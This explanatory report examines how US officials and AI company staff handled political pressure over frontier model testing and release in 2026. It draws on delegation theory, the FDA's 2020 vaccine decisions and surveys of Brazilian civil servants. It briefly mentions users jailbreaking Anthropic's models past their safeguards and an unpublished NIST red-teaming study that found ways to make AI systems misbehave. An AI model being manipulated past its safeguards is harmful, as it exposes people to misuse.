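# How government officials and AI company staff respond to political pressure over frontier AI

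## What is political pressure on a frontier AI decision, and whom does it reach?

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story that ran in the Hindustan Times, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, was one of those officials and that the halt was to last while agencies carried out a new executive order. CAISI continued testing models for the government without publishing the results.

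Political pressure is an attempt by elected leaders or their appointees to get staff or a company to make a different decision than they otherwise would. In the United States, such attempts have extra influence because few settled procedures govern these decisions. CNN noted in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026) that in June 2026 the country had no consistent federal framework for AI and companies were unsure which agency was in charge. Much therefore depended on phone calls, requests and who happened to hold which post.

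A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the summer of 2026, frontier models included Mythos and Fable, from the American company Anthropic, and GPT-5.6, from its competitor OpenAI, but newer models have since overtaken them. US policy also uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model", from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models pass it. Outsiders can usually tell whether a model is at the frontier in the ordinary sense, but they cannot check whether it is "covered".

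A release decision determines whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards a company makes a model available. An oversight decision determines who examines the model, what they look for and who sees the results. The halt at CAISI concerned oversight. Some demands concern both. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review, according to a Politico story relayed in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That request concerned both who tests a model and when a company may give it to anyone abroad.

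### The people involved

Elected leaders are the president and the members of Congress, who do not always want the same thing. In August 2026 Congress started asking why CAISI's reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Political appointees are officials whom the elected leaders choose and can remove, such as Cairncross, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Appointees both receive pressure and pass it on. On 12 June, Lutnick telephoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at President Trump's direction to announce export controls on the company's models, as Axios reported in *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

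Career officials are civil servants who are hired on merit and stay when governments change. Agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, rely on them for technical work. The directorship of CAISI doesn't fit clearly into either group, because it is a technical post but the White House forced out one holder within days.

At the companies, executives make the release decisions and take calls from government officials. Employees build and test the models, and pressure mostly reaches them second-hand. OpenAI's staff learned from a memo by chief executive Sam Altman that the government was approving access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer". But employees have knowledge that officials need. During the June dispute, Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and co-founder Tom Brown went through how the models behave under stress with government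 specialists, line by line.

Companies face pressure from officials and also lobby them. The dispute over Anthropic's models began when Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, warned the administration that users could "jailbreak" them, meaning get past their safeguards. OpenAI talked to administration officials about preserving CAISI's power. This kind of lobbying falls outside the definition of political pressure, but it can prompt an appointee's demand, so more than one party may have wanted a decision changed.

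### The means of pressure

Leaders can put pressure on an agency through hiring and firing. In April 2026 the White House asked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign only days after he began to lead CAISI. Leaders can also control whether an agency's findings, or the rules it works under, are published. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. They can move a task to another office. When the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, it named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. They also influence budgets, so they can offer an agency more money or threaten to cut its funding.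 CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and some people told the Associated Press that working closer to the president might bring it more.

The government uses different tools against companies, including contracts, legal orders and informal requests. In February 2026 the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, as Straight Arrow News recounted in *Third AI leader out in a year*. In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to take two models offline. Later that month, about two weeks after the order against Anthropic, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of partners with government approval. Such requests have no legal force, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best products has reason to treat one as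 more than a suggestion.

Public statements reach everyone at once. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Such remarks are not orders, but a civil servant drafting a risk assessment can infer from them how the president is likely to receive it.

### Direction, suppression and retaliation

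Not all of this is improper, and much of the argument about individual cases comes from running different things together.

Lawful direction is an instruction about goals, priorities or procedure from someone with the authority to give it. Voters choose governments partly to give such instructions, and a civil servant who dislikes one has not been wronged. In June 2025, for example, Lutnick announced that the Biden-era AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. The new name dropped the word "safety", but the unit's main work stayed much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. Executive Order 14409 is also open direction, which anyone can read and object to. It names the responsible officials and sets deadlines. It asks for a framework under which developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other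 trusted partners get it, and it disclaims any mandatory licence.

An order to change or hide a technical finding concerns a fact rather than a goal. A minister may decide that a model should go on sale despite a known weakness. But if the minister also has the weakness removed from the test report, nobody else can judge whether the decision was sensible.

Retaliation is punishment for something a person or company has already done or said, or for the people they associate with. It also affects the target's colleagues, who learn what can happen to them if they object.

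Real cases seldom fit neatly into one category. The halt to CAISI's reports covered all its public assessments, and officials tied it to the executive order; the published accounts do not link it to any one unwelcome result. On that evidence it looks more like direction than suppression, though, like suppression, it prevents outsiders from checking the work. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be "altered or muted", but the story gives no instance of this. The removal of Burns is harder to classify. Straight Arrow News attributes it to his ties to Anthropic, which would make it a penalty for association. A Commerce Department official gave the Daily Signal a milder account, saying that the department thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and picked someone else while he was still going through onboarding (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap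 Former Anthropic Researcher*).

### Pressure towards release and against it

Political pressure can favor either speed or caution, so politicians are not always pushing for speed against more cautious technical staff. When Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute, he promised that innovators would no longer be "limited by these standards". In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted fewer safeguards on Anthropic's models. By June, the same administration was forcing those models off the market and asking OpenAI to hold back its own.

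Part of the explanation is that officials in the administration disagreed with each other. Cairncross and Bessent wanted security to count for more in model evaluation, while David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, whoever ran it. Officials were split in the same way over Chinese models. The NSA and Cairncross's office had considered an advisory discouraging American companies from using them, but officials who worried about innovation got that proposal and others dropped. This makes it hard for a tester at CAISI to guess what the White House wants, because a report that a model is dangerous might please one senior official and annoy another.

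### How people respond

The basic vocabulary comes from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), which sets out two responses to a firm, organisation or country that has become unsatisfactory. Exit means leaving, which for an official or employee is resigning, transferring or declining to join. Voice means staying and objecting, openly or through internal channels. Loyalty affects the choice, since a person attached to an institution is more inclined to stay and object.

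Exit and voice interfere with each other. Hirschman observed that voice weakens badly when an organisation's most valuable members leave. In a small testing unit, the evaluators best able to explain why an order is technically unsound probably also have the best job offers elsewhere. Hirschman also noted the "extreme reluctance" of Americans in public office to resign in protest, which puzzled him because Americans favour exit in most other matters.

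People can also voice objections by resigning, if they speak publicly when they leave. Chris Fall, who succeeded Burns at CAISI, resigned in July 2026 after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure to Axios for *Scoop* (2026), but the administration did not disclose the reason and the public heard nothing from Fall, so outsiders cannot tell whether he resigned in protest. An Anthropic engineer who resigned later that year publicly warned about the dangers of AI development, and the Associated Press reports that Trump made a series of policy changes afterward. People did hear the engineer's complaint, though it was about the technology and not political interference.

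Hirschman returned to the scheme in a later survey, which added new economic arguments in favour of voice. A more recent reassessment, *Taking Voice Seriously*, argues that leaders should respond to dissatisfied members who can leave easily and to those who cannot leave at all, and that the problem arises with members who can leave only with difficulty. The argument was made about voucher schemes for public services. If it also holds for workplaces, the people with the least influence would be those who could leave only with difficulty, rather than researchers with several job offers or officials with nowhere else to go.

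Exit and voice do not cover everyone who stays, and later research on civil servants added compliance, foot-dragging and sabotage. Compliance is doing what the leader asks. It can be combined with voice, as when OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 and Altman told his staff that the company had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". Foot-dragging, which researchers also call shirking, means carrying out an order slowly or minimally without openly refusing it. An example would be a reviewer taking six weeks over a check that needs one. Sabotage means actively but covertly working to make a policy fail, as a tester would by rigging an evaluation so that a model missed its release date.

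Anticipatory compliance is doing what a leader is expected to want before being asked, and it is the hardest of these to detect because there is no order to find. A possible case dates from the change of government in 2025. NIST had completed a report on an exercise in which researchers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, but never published it. The technology news site MPost, in *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025), attributes this to possible conflict with the new administration's policy. It does not name who decided, so this could be anticipatory compliance by staff who guessed at an appointee's wishes, or suppression of a finding on the appointee's order.

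### What kind of evidence exists

Most of what is known about the AI cases comes from journalists whose sources are unnamed. These sources often have good reason to stay anonymous. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and they wanted anonymity so that current staff would not suffer for it. But unnamed sources also take sides. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had at first refused to do anything about the jailbreak, while a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused. Readers cannot tell which account is right. The coverage is also biased, because nobody has a motive to call a reporter when people quietly comply with pressure.

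Official documents are more reliable but cover less. CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that in December 2026 the White House published dates six companies had agreed to under a voluntary accord, including a deadline at the end of that month for an external auditor. Such a document establishes what the companies accepted, but not what they would have done if nobody had asked.

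Researchers have studied civil servants more generally through surveys about how they respond to instructions they object to, and through experiments that vary the instruction and compare the reactions. Unlike news stories, experiments can separate the effect of the pressure from the temperament of the people under it. However, most of the officials studied had nothing to do with AI, and people may describe themselves in a survey as braver or more obedient than they are at work.

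## Why do some agencies withstand political pressure better than others?

A president who wants to know whether a new AI model could help someone attack a power grid has to ask people who understand the question better, and they may want something different, such as more caution or a faster release. Political scientists and economists call this the delegation problem. The leader (the "principal") benefits from an agency's knowledge but is worse off when its aims differ from the leader's own. An agency is in a stronger position when the leader would lose a lot by overruling it.

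### The cost of overruling an expert

Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, trace the formal study of delegation to a 1984 paper by the economist Bengt Holmström. In a simple version of his model, a policy and a shock add up to an outcome:

outcome = policy + shock

For a frontier model, the policy could be how freely people may use it, and the shock could be how dangerous it turns out to be. The leader's preferred outcome is 0 and the agency's is b. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the actual outcome and its preferred outcome, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. The shock is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and only the agency observes it.

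If the leader delegates, the agency sets the policy at b minus the shock, so the outcome is always b and the leader loses b². If he decides alone, his best policy is 0, because the shock averages 0. The outcome then equals the shock, and his expected loss is the average of the squared shock, which is 1/3. He therefore delegates when b² is less than 1/3, which means b is less than about 0.58.

If the leader and the experts disagree by b = 0.3, his loss is 0.09 when he delegates and 0.33 when he decides alone, so he does much better by delegating. If b is 0.8, his loss from delegating is 0.64, so he would rather decide alone. The leader accepts more disagreement when he faces more uncertainty. If the shock can range from −2 to 2, his loss from deciding alone is 4/3, and he delegates for b up to about 1.15. This would favour delegation for frontier AI, where politicians know little about what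 a new model can do.

Leaders can also delegate within limits. If the agency always wants a higher outcome than the leader does, he can forbid it to set the policy above 1 − b. The agency then gets its preferred outcome when the policy it wants is under the cap, and otherwise sets the policy at the cap. The leader's expected loss falls from b² to b² − (2/3)b³. With b at 0.8, that is about 0.30, slightly better than guessing. A leader who can impose this cap has some reason to delegate at any b below 1. Laws work in a similar way. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Asymmetric Information, Delegation, and the Structure of Policy-Making*, studied why Congress sometimes writes very detailed laws and sometimes leaves the details to agencies.

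These results depend on the set-up. When Anesi and Seidmann let the shock take only a finite number of values, they found that for moderate disagreements a slightly closer agency is not always better for the leader, who may even prefer an amateur. That could matter for AI testing, which often sorts models into a few categories, such as above or below a threshold. Nobody has measured b for an AI agency, so the model can help identify what leads a leader to grant more or less independence, but it can't be used to work out how much an actual agency should have.

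It also assumes that the agency makes the decision, whereas CAISI mostly gives advice. Once an adviser has truthfully reported the shock, the leader can cancel it himself and get exactly the outcome he wants, so he has no need to defer. An adviser who expects this may slant the report. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a leader does better by handing over the decision than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the leader's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the leader worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Leaders may still keep their vetoes because an unwelcome decision embarrasses them immediately, while the benefits of trusting an agency take time to appear.

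### Appointees and staff

If the leader can choose whom to delegate to, the obvious choice is someone who agrees with him. Political scientists call this the ally principle, and it helps explain why pressure on an agency so often starts with who runs it. But an agency head does not do all the work. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010) models the agency as a boss and a subordinate who both know the shock. The subordinate makes the first choice, and the boss can change it, but doing so takes time and effort.

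Suppose the boss loses 0.04 by overturning staff work, and each person's loss from an outcome is again its squared distance from the one he prefers. The boss then leaves alone any outcome within 0.2 of the one he prefers, because 0.2² is 0.04. If the boss wants 0 and the subordinate wants 0.15, the outcome is 0.15. If the subordinate wants 0.6, he proposes something that leads to exactly 0.2, and the boss lets it stand. A new boss changes the outcome less when overturning staff work brings a larger loss, and may not change it at all if what he wants is also close enough to what the staff want.

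Leaders can respond by picking an agency head who is more extreme than they are. In the same example, with staff at 0.6, a president who wants 0 should appoint a head who wants −0.2, because the staff will then settle for 0. If an appointee seems more extreme than the president, the president may have chosen him for this reason, or may simply have liked him.

Evidence on the ally principle is mixed. Researchers can rarely measure what agencies want, so they usually test whether Congress delegates more when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. As Jo recounts, Epstein and O'Halloran found this pattern in important laws Congress passed after the Second World War, but Craig Volden found no such link in state welfare programmes between 1935 and 1996.

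### Monitoring

A leader who distrusts an agency can also check its work. In the simple model, he should learn the shock himself and decide alone whenever the cost of learning it, k, is less than both b² and 1/3. An agency is therefore safer when its knowledge is hard to duplicate. In Gailmard's *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion*, the legislature can pay for investigations before delegating, and officials can break their limits at some loss to themselves.

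In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways Congress can monitor agencies. In "police patrols", Congress looks for problems itself, for example by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). With "fire alarms", Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court, then waits for them to complain. This takes Congress less effort, and it means Congress may still control an agency even when it holds no hearings.

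Scholars disagree about how well legislative oversight works. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe one camp that assumes experts will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating amounts to giving up power, and another that assumes oversight is enough to prevent this. Brookings' *A Congressional Oversight Office* argues that polarisation has led Congress largely to abandon routine patrols. If so, oversight depends more on fire alarms, meaning complaints from outsiders, who need information to raise them. A company or university researcher cannot complain that officials softened a test result if nobody outside the government has seen any results.

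Monitoring can protect an agency as well as restrain it. An agency answers to both Congress and the president, so one that has been open with a congressional committee can turn to that committee when the White House makes an improper demand.

### Why officials become experts

The discussion so far has taken the agency's knowledge as given. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, ask why officials would acquire it, given that learning is hard and much of what they learn is useful only in government. Their model has two periods and two types of official: "zealots", who care about policy, and "slackers", who care only about material rewards. In the first period an official decides whether to put in the effort to become an expert. He then decides whether to stay for the second period or leave for a job that pays more, and the legislature decides how much discretion to give him.

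Slackers never invest in expertise, because they plan to leave for better pay. Zealots invest only if they expect to stay and to have a say over policy. Suppose, for example, that becoming an expert takes a zealot effort worth 3 units, and that using the expertise to influence policy is worth 2 units to him in each of two periods. One period is not enough to make up for the effort, but two are. If he has a probability p of keeping his job for the second period, the expected benefit is 2 + 2p, so he invests when p is above one half. If staying also means giving up pay worth 0.5 units, p has to be above two thirds. If he gives up 1 unit or more, even complete job security is not enough. An AI evaluator with an offer from OpenAI or Anthropic may well be in that last position.

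Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature can have "politicized competence" or no competence at all. In the first case, experts stay but have policy preferences of their own. In the second, officials have no discretion, learn nothing beyond routine and leave. The old civil-service ideal of "neutral competence", in which experts serve any government equally willingly, occurs in the model only if the officials and the legislature already want the same thing.

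The harm from political pressure is delayed. A leader who overrules the experts today still has their knowledge, but the next recruits will see less point in acquiring it. This applies only to knowledge that loses some of its value outside government. AI evaluators can sell their general skill in testing models almost anywhere, so they have reason to acquire it whatever the government does. Knowledge of classified threats or of how agencies use a model is harder to take elsewhere, and a government testing body has to develop it itself.

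### Reputation and outside allies

In these models, agencies have only as much freedom as politicians give them or fail to police. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter thinks some agencies win more. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), he examined why the US Post Office and Department of Agriculture came to shape policy between 1862 and 1928 while the Interior Department mostly did not.

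He argues that an agency's autonomy depends on several connected conditions. Its officials must want something different from what politicians want, since otherwise there is no autonomy to observe. They must also be able to plan and carry out programmes. They then need a reputation for doing so among groups varied enough that no single party or industry controls them. Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, campaigned for food regulation alongside women's clubs, state chemists and journalists, and Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906. Politicians defer to an agency with supporters like these because they would lose votes or allies by opposing it.

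Carpenter developed the idea in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He treats an agency's reputation as what outside audiences believe about it. Those audiences may care about different things: whether the agency gets results, does good science, follows fair procedures or protects people. The FDA's standing grew greatly after 1962, when the public learned that one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, had refused to clear thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad.

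Reputation is hard to separate from the other advantages of successful agencies. The FDA is also large, has strong legal powers, and must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. An agency might also protect its reputation in ways that harm the public. Patients who die waiting for the FDA to approve a good drug seldom get the attention that its approval of a dangerous one does, so an agency that worries about its image may be too cautious.

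### The FDA in autumn 2020

The first Trump administration was a hard test of this account. A presidential election was due on 3 November 2020, and Trump wanted a Covid-19 vaccine quickly. On 22 August he accused the "deep state, or whoever" at the FDA of slowing vaccine trials to delay results until after the election.

The FDA's recent record gave reason to doubt that it would resist political pressure. In March it had authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug the president promoted, for emergency use, and in June it withdrew the authorisation. On 23 August, the day after the president's accusation, it authorised convalescent plasma, a treatment made from the blood of recovered patients. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, greatly overstated the benefit at the announcement and soon apologised.

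On 8 September the chief executives of nine vaccine makers, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, publicly pledged to seek authorisation only after large trials that met the requirements of expert regulators such as the FDA. Two days later, eight senior FDA career officials wrote in a signed *USA Today* article that they would follow the science and warned that political interference would make the agency lose credibility. They objected publicly and kept their jobs, which Hirschman would have called voice.

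The dispute was over how long vaccine trials should follow participants. FDA staff wanted at least half of a trial's participants to be observed for at least two months after their last dose, partly because side effects of vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. That made an authorisation before the election very unlikely. On 23 September Trump said that the White House "may or may not" approve the stricter guidance and that it sounded political. The guidance did not appear for about two weeks, but the FDA had already told the companies what it expected. On 6 October the FDA included the standard in briefing papers for its outside advisory committee and published the formal guidance, *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19*. Trump called it "another political hit job" on Twitter.

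Pfizer applied on 20 November, once it had the two months of safety data. The advisers voted in favour on 10 December and the FDA authorised the vaccine the next day. The Washington Post reported that Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, had told Hahn on a call to authorise the vaccine that day or resign. Hahn disputed this account and said Meadows had encouraged the agency to keep working quickly.

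Most of this fits Carpenter's theory well. The companies had a commercial reason to support a strict regulator, because a vaccine that people distrusted would be worth much less. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who would definitely or probably get a Covid-19 vaccine fell from 72% in May to 51% in September. The White House would have gained little from overruling the FDA, because the manufacturers had committed to waiting and it could not authorise a vaccine that nobody had submitted. Hahn, a political appointee, also sided with the staff on the standard.

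However, the FDA had the same reputation a few months earlier, when it gave way on hydroxychloroquine. One difference is that no group of powerful companies had much to lose if the FDA authorised an old, cheap drug too easily. This suggests a reputation helps an agency most when it has allies who need that particular decision to be trusted. But these are only two decisions, and they differed in many other ways, including how much attention the public was paying.

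It is also unclear how much the two-month rule changed the date. Pfizer announced its first efficacy results on 9 November and said then that it had dropped an earlier planned analysis after discussions with the FDA. Without the rule, the company might have applied a little sooner, but probably not before the election unless it had also analysed its data earlier.

### How the American, British and European AI bodies compare

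The three best-known public bodies that examine frontier models have very different legal foundations. CAISI, which the administration renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, has no founding statute and exists at the Commerce Department's discretion. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* notes that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for Congress to make it a permanent unit of NIST. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and also has no founding statute. The European Commission set up the EU AI Office by a decision of January 2024, and the office works under the EU's AI Act, which gives the Commission powers over the developers of general-purpose models. The table describes all three as of late 2026.

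| | CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce Department decision; no statute of its own | Part of a government department; no statute of its own | Commission decision of 2024; powers come from the AI Act |
| Power to compel testing | None; developers take part voluntarily | None; developers take part voluntarily | Yes, through the Commission, which can demand information and access to models and fine developers |
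| Budget | $10 million a year, according to Associated Press | About $80 million a year, going by the ratio that Associated Press gives | A share of the Commission's budget, so not directly comparable |
| Who appoints the head | The Commerce Department, in practice subject to the White House | The department, under civil-service rules | The European Commission |
| Who may publish | The centre, unless political superiors forbid it, as they did in 2026 | The institute, subject to ministers and its agreements with developers | The Commission, subject to rules on trade secrets |

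CAISI is the easiest of these agencies to redirect. A new secretary can rename it or change its tasks without asking Congress. It also lacks a permanent head. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director took over as acting director in July 2026, so one political appointee now holds both posts. In Jo's terms, a boss can easily overturn a small staff's work if he only has to withhold a report.

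The centre has some allies in Congress and at OpenAI, which has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. But these allies are less useful to it than vaccine makers were to the FDA, because a drug company needs the FDA's permission to sell a new vaccine, whereas an AI company can release a model without the centre's permission. The centre also struggles to earn a wider reputation while it doesn't publish, because outsiders have no recent work to judge it by.

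UK AISI has more money and is better protected from changes in leadership, since the department hires its senior staff on merit as civil servants. But its access to models is not secure. In September 2026, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute, which had no legal power to demand access. A British minister who disliked its work could also shrink it or give it other tasks without a vote in Parliament.

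The AI Office has the strongest formal powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can order developers of general-purpose models to hand over documents. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer complies, or if a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, the Commission can evaluate the model itself and ask for access to the source code. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can formally warn the office about a dangerous model.

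These powers came into force only in August 2026, and they belong to the Commission, whose members are politicians. A commissioner who wants a trade deal with Washington could tell the office to go easy on an American company. Abolishing the powers would be much harder, because it would require new EU legislation.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) give a reason to look beyond testing powers. They distinguish the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, and argue that nothing now connects the three. For most AI companies, outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. The AI Act is a partial exception. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop AI as "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it, so they would still want evidence that the Act works.

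### Should officials resist at all?

An agency that can withstand political pressure can also ignore voters. The political scientist Carl Friedrich argued in 1940 that elected politicians could no longer supervise modern government in detail, because they didn't understand enough of it. He thought responsible officials had to meet technical standards, as judged by fellow experts, and respond to what the public wanted. Herman Finer, another political scientist, replied in 1941 that this left officials to judge themselves. He wanted elected representatives to direct them "to the most minute degree that is technically feasible", and he warned that conscientious experts can do harm because they are sure they are right.

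Defenders of presidential control make a similar case today. Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Presidential Administration* (2001) that presidential direction makes agencies more accountable and more effective, since voters know who the president is but can't name the official who wrote a rule. Supporters of the "unitary executive" theory go further, arguing that the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so officials who defy him have no democratic authority. In *Tales from the Swamp* (2022), James Sherk, who worked on civil-service policy in Trump's White House, collected former appointees' accounts of career staff who withheld information or delayed work they disliked. These accounts give only one side, but Gailmard and Patty's model gives some reason to take the worry seriously, because in it the officials who stay and become experts are the ones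 who care about policy.

On the other side, the legal scholar Jon Michaels argues in *Constitutional Coup* (2017) that an independent civil service checks the executive branch from inside, much as courts and legislatures do from outside. Carpenter also argues that independent agencies often served the public well, though he did not claim that they always do.

Much of the disagreement is about which decisions are technical. How dangerous a model is and how much danger the country should accept are different questions, and Finer's argument is stronger for the second. The two-month rule in 2020 involved both. Scientists could say when side effects usually appear, but that did not determine how many weeks of waiting were worth the deaths in the meantime. The economist Alex Tabarrok and others argued that regulators gave too little weight to the harm from delay. A president could reasonably have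 agreed and said so openly.

Even then, the officials were applying a law as well as using their own judgement. Congress, which is also elected, had required that a product's known and potential benefits outweigh its risks before it receives an emergency authorisation. An official who applies that standard against a president's wishes may therefore still be obeying elected leaders. Kagan herself made an exception for cases in which an agency applies rules to a particular party, because presidential involvement there would be unfair. Testing one company's model is close to such a case, while deciding which risks to test for is more like general policy.

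Supporters of linking CAISSI more closely to the president hope that this would bring it prominence and money, while Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, asked the government to explain its decisions in public. Both Finer and Friedrich would have needed this, because voters cannot hold a president responsible for overruling his experts unless they know that he did it, and other scientists cannot correct the experts without seeing their work.

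## What do civil servants do when political leaders press them?

Most civil servants tell researchers that they would argue against an order they considered harmful, and far fewer say that they would secretly obstruct it. Officials who have been through such a conflict often say that people avoided attention, did a little less or left. Much of the research comes from Brazil, where political scientists studied officials under Michel Temer, a president widely seen as corrupt, and under Jair Bolsonaro, whom many of them regarded as a threat to democracy. The orders in these studies are mostly harmful or undemocratic, so they are more extreme than those in a typical dispute over testing an AI model.

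### What Brazilian officials said they would do

Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021) surveyed federal civil servants in Brazil between July and September 2017 for *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage*. President Michel Temer had taken office after Congress impeached the elected president, and his approval rating fell to about 3% in some polls. The researchers chose this period partly because few people would dispute that officials had reason to distrust him.

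They asked officials to imagine that management insisted on a policy that the officials were convinced was against the public interest and could significantly harm society. Respondents then rated how often they would react in each of six ways, from "never" to "always or almost always".

| Reaction | Share who would do it "often" or more |
|---|---|
| Try to convince management to stop the policy | 64.3% |
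| Privately try to convince colleagues not to implement it | 38.3% |
| Quit their position if they had to implement it | 33.7% |
| Privately try to inform outside groups or the media | 30.4% |
| Privately try to disobey and not implement it | 25.1% |
| Privately try to undermine it inside the agency | 24.4% |

The frequency scale doesn't suit every reaction, such as quitting, which a person can't do often. Schuster and colleagues count all four private reactions as sabotage, although the fifth row is closer to foot-dragging and the fourth could describe a whistleblower. About 12% of respondents would do all four private reactions at least often. Only 7.5% would rarely or never do anything on the list, so only they would reliably carry out the order without resistance.

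The study focused on public service motivation, a person's wish to serve the public. The researchers measured it with 16 statements such as "I am willing to risk personal loss to help society". More motivated officials were more inclined to object, quit or commit sabotage, but the difference was much smaller for sabotage. An official who scored one point higher on motivation scored about 0.7 points higher on objecting, 0.5 on quitting and 0.2 on sabotage, with each reaction scored from 0 to 4.

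Managers were more willing than other staff to object or quit and less willing to sabotage. Officials who thought the government could easily dismiss them, or whose bosses supervised them closely, were also less willing to sabotage, but neither condition was clearly linked to objecting or quitting. If these links are causal, a leader who makes jobs less secure would reduce covert obstruction without silencing open critics, but a survey taken at one moment can't establish causation.

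The sample is another reason for caution. Of 26,616 officials invited, 3,999 responded and 1,695 answered all the questions on motivation and sabotage. About 90% of respondents had been to university, compared with 75% of federal staff. People who like to see themselves as public-spirited may also overstate their willingness to object. Schuster and colleagues reply that motivation was also associated with sabotage, which is less flattering to admit, so the wish to look good is unlikely to fully explain the results.

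### Asking about things people hide

Even in an anonymous survey, an official may not want to admit that he would obstruct an order. A list experiment lets him answer without admitting it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and ask them only how many statements on a list apply to them. One group sees four statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would secretly delay the order".

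Suppose the first group averages 1.8 and the second averages 2.1. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the extra 0.3 should come from the sensitive statement, implying that about 30% of people would delay the order. This estimate is valid only if respondents count honestly and the fifth statement does not change how they answer the other four.

The privacy comes at a high price in precision. With 557 respondents split evenly and a standard deviation of 1 in each group's answers, the 95% margin of error is

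1.96 × √(1/278 + 1/279) ≈ 0.17

or about 17 percentage points either way. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 47%. A direct question to the same 557 people would have a margin of about 4 points, though people might lie in answer to it. A list experiment would need more than 6,000 respondents to get its margin down to 5 points.

Lobo, Marinho and colleagues (2025) ran two list experiments with 557 federal treasury attorneys in Brazil while a far-right president was in office. In *Bureaucrats' willingness to resist democratic backsliding*, they report that many attorneys would shirk if given antidemocratic instructions and that fewer would commit sabotage. Resistance was stronger among attorneys who were not political appointees and who saw their role as autonomous.

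If half of the 557 attorneys saw their role as autonomous and half did not, the estimate for each half would have a margin of error of about 24 points, and the difference between the two estimates would have a margin of about 33. More elaborate statistical models can narrow these margins somewhat, but a sample of this size is likely to show only large differences between groups.

Treasury attorneys are also unusually well placed to refuse an order. Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal affairs site, describes Brazil's federal government lawyers as well paid, selected through competitive exams, tenured, and entitled to due process. Lawyers who think an instruction is illegal can also say so as part of their job.

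Guedes-Neto (2026), who co-wrote the study, notes in *Experimentos de survey na administração pública brasileira* that fewer officials may sabotage an authoritarian policy in practice than such experiments suggest, because resisting has real consequences at work. A list experiment makes it safer for officials to tell the truth about what they expect to do, but they can be wrong about that.

### What makes officials object openly

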